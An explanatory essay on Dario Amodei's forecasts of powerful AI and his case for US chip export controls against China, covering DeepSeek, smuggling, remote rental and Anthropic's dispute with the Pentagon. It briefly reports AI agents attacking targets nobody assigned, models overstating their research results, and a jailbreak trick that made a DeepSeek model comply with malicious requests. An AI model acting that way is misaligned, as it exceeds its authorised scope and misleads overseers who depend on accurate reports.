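Amodei's description fits mathematics best. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Either way, models can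 now prove unsolved theorems, and large numbers of copies can work together on one problem. Ten thousand is well short of millions, but companies already run copies on an enormous scale to serve the more than one billion people who use AI.

Whether AI meets Amodei's definition on long tasks is harder to judge. In January Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Amodei's definition includes tasks that take weeks, and it requires the judgement of a smart employee. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building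 Itself Yet*. The OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had given them were certainly working on their own, but they didn't show the judgement of a smart employee, who would have asked before acting.

The clearest evidence against the forecast is that models have struggled with research, which should not be so hard for a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability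 to invent.

Models are also behind on physical work. The definition requires only that a model can operate robots and equipment, and in that narrow sense models already qualify. But in November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models also fell short with ordinary office software earlier in the year. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 in fifteen months, but that models still had to become more reliable before companies could depend on them.

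Parts of the definition may never be tested conclusively, because there is no agreed way to decide, for example, whether a novel is extremely good. Amodei had a little real doubt about tasks whose success is hard to verify, including writing a novel, planning a mission to Mars and making a discovery like CRISPR. His own test is informal. He told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed, and in February 2026 he said, "We don't have that now." In June he was still writing about it as something in the future.

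The period in the Paris statement has almost thirteen months left. If it ends without powerful AI, Amodei can fairly point out that he said "possibly". The outer limit of 2030 is the only part of the forecast that could clearly turn out to be wrong.

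## What did Amodei want done about China?

Amodei wanted the United States to keep China from getting advanced AI chips in very large numbers. Because he expected powerful AI by about 2027, he cared more about who would have chips in the next few years than about who would make the best ones in 2040. He argued this most fully in early 2025, after a cheap and capable Chinese model led many people to think the American chip rules had failed.

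### DeepSeek and the chip rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024. It came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said it cost about $6 million to train. In January 2025 the company released R1, which added training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

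The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. According to Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House committee, the first rules set limits on a chip's processing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, a degraded version of its H100, to comply with those rules. The government banned the H800 in October 2023, but Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is poor for training models but good for running them. In its last days, the Biden administration issued another rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes it as the most comprehensive American attempt so far to regulate access to computing power worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew the framework before it was due to take effect in May 2025.

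On Hard Fork, Amodei talked about China mainly as a political danger. Benzinga quoted him as saying he had worried for ten years that AI could become an engine of autocracy, and that the possibilities were very dark if most of a government's enforcers were no longer human. He also said he was relieved to hear the Trump administration might tighten export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains the worry about enforcers by noting that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everybody else, which has limited what they can do.

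### The argument for export controls

Amodei had made the full case a few weeks before the podcast, in an essay and in another interview. The essay was Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from late January 2025. Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, then questioned him at length for the podcast ChinaTalk. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI will take millions of advanced chips, costing tens of billions of dollars.
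2. China cannot make enough good chips of its own in the years that matter.
3. If the United States and its allies withhold theirs, democracies will have powerful AI first, and perhaps alone for a time.
4. That lead will give them room to make their own systems safe.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs did not refute the claim about millions of chips, because cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips. If a model that costs $10 million to train can solve 40 percent of a set of coding tasks, a method that is twice as efficient would let a company get the same result for $5 million. In practice, the company spends the full $10 million or more to get a better model, because better models are worth so much.

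He also thought V3 was roughly as cheap as anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse by a factor of about two, which brings the expected cost to about an eighth of Sonnet's, not far from $6 million. Outsiders can't check this properly because he would not give Sonnet's exact cost. But Allen independently supports a related point, that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips in total, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the large American AI companies had.

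If that is right, the controls had barely constrained DeepSeek by early 2025, as Amodei more or less accepted. He said the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. His case therefore depended on a prediction that they would matter once a competitive model needed a million or more. Some evidence now supports that prediction. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that leading Chinese AI companies named a shortage of computing power as a chief constraint and blamed export controls for it. Those companies have a motive to complain, though, because they want to buy the chips.

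### Nvidia's objection

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same week as Amodei's essay, took the opposite view. It argued that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use their computing power more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding China up while costing American firms sales. Nvidia similarly argues that the fewer chips it sells in China, the more customers its main Chinese rival, Huawei, will have.

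Amodei told ChinaTalk that Nvidia was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but that in AI such a period was "almost irrelevant". So the two sides disagree more about when powerful AI will arrive than about chips. Huawei catching up in 2038 would matter little if powerful AI arrives by 2030. But if powerful AI takes until 2040, the United States will have given a competitor many years of guaranteed customers for little benefit.

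In the short run, the figures support Amodei. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese firms cannot get the extreme ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips, and they struggle to produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Beijing also began its big chip subsidies years before the controls, which makes it harder to blame the controls for China's ambitions. Anthropic argues that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, and therefore many chips. That is plausible, though Amodei himself called V3's engineering impressive.

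Amodei kept campaigning against chip sales to China as policy moved against him. Axios' *Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says* (2025) gave his view that September in its headline. By January 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip much stronger than the H20, which he had already wanted to ban. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said at Davos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison overstates his own position. Nobody proposes sharing nuclear weapons for approved uses, but he had told ChinaTalk that American companies should let people in China use their models for drug development and cleaner energy, as long as the companies blocked requests about weapons.

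The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but they benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, describes a public rebuke from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the issue. However, Anthropic also gives up some revenue for its position by refusing to do business with firms linked to the Chinese state, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic's financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the company's figures against other people's.

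### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Amodei expected some smuggling. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he said about 10,000 of DeepSeek's chips were H100s, which the company must have smuggled or obtained through a front in another country. (Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.) He thought smuggling could not reach the scale that mattered, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

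A Chinese company can avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad, for example by training a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. When Schneider raised this, Amodei was not very worried. He said the United States can cut off a rented chip at once, whereas a company that owns its chips can make "model after model". But he thought somebody would eventually have to stop the practice, at least on a large scale. Fifteen months later Anthropic gave such loopholes much more weight, naming them as one of the two ways Chinese companies had stayed close to the frontier. The other was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model.

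Since 19 November 2026, the US has required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said it wanted to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more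 if it lost access to such data centres entirely. Such a delay would be the kind of effect Amodei predicted, but the report relied on unnamed sources and the rule is only weeks old.

Chinese models have spread in the United States itself. The best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are Chinese, though some months behind the leading American systems. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that open weights were mostly "a red herring", because customers chose the strongest model and didn't seem to care whether they could download it. In May 2026 Anthropic still wrote that businesses were slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed American ones. But in November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise (The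 Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Having the weights makes a model easier to customise, an advantage Amodei seems to have underrated.

### What the lead is for

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about an AI race and that export controls were his answer to it. If the United States and China are neck and neck, neither can risk stopping to check whether its systems are safe. Opponents of AI legislation in the United States argue that China will jump ahead if America slows down, which he called "absolutely correct". But a country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Holding its rival back would widen its lead without the loss of time for care that comes from going faster itself. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve.

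The lead has never been close to that. Amodei estimated that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months" and hoped that tighter rules could widen it to between 12 and 24 months. If the United States had an eight-month lead and used six months of it for safety, only two would remain. That is a serious problem for anyone who also wants the industry to slow down, as Amodei has since September 2026. China could also erase a lead by stealing the models. Amodei said that keeping them from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging", and Anthropic's security at the time was at ASL-2, which he described as relatively ordinary for a technology company.

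The leader also has no obligation to use its advantage for safety. In the essay, Amodei wrote that because AI systems can help build smarter ones, a temporary lead might become a lasting one, and the United States and its allies could "take a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". A country with that aim would have a strong reason not to pause. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* characterized the essay as offering all-powerful American-owned AI in place of all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. That reading is unkind but has some basis, though Amodei also wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

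Talk like this may also make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, though Amodei was already sceptical that much cooperation was possible. He told ChinaTalk that American companies all answer to the same law, but that the two governments are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with nobody above them to enforce a promise. He understood that American officials had raised AI safety with China and found little interest. He thought treaties might make things 10 percent safer, which was worth having, but that only overwhelming evidence of danger would persuade either side to stop. Anthropic argues that talks will go best when the United States is well ahead. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that a country with a lasting lead would offer fair terms.

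Amodei was friendlier about DeepSeek's staff, whom he called "smart, curious researchers", and said he hoped they would come to work in the United States. He was less impressed by the company's safeguards. When Anthropic tested models for information that could help someone make a biological weapon, DeepSeek's did worse than almost any other and had no blocks at all against providing it. US government testers later found that a newer version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

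### Limits on democratic governments

A democracy could also use AI to replace soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei supported using AI for national defence but absolutely ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He found autonomous weapons a harder case. He worried mainly that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people direct a force that used to need the cooperation of thousands. He has since said that democratic governments may make full use of the technology but not in "ways that undermine our own values", according to CEO Interviews.

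Within weeks of the essay, Amodei had to apply the rule to a customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of February, Trump accused the company of endangering troops and ordered the federal government to stop working with it. The administration also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei answered that the company was patriotic and had been the first AI start-up to serve the military in a classified setting. The clashes continued into the summer, and by June the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic itself. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the conflict to the company's decision not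 to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington.

The Pentagon's position has some force because voters elected the government, not Amodei, and Anthropic itself wrote in May that responsibility for AI should rest with "democratically elected governments". Amodei replied, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that the technology has advanced faster than the law and Congress should set the limits. Until it does, a use can be lawful simply because legislators haven't considered it yet.

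The refusal is hard to reconcile with his reason for building AI, which is that when careful people hold back, less careful ones do the work. He refused even though the Pentagon could go to another supplier.
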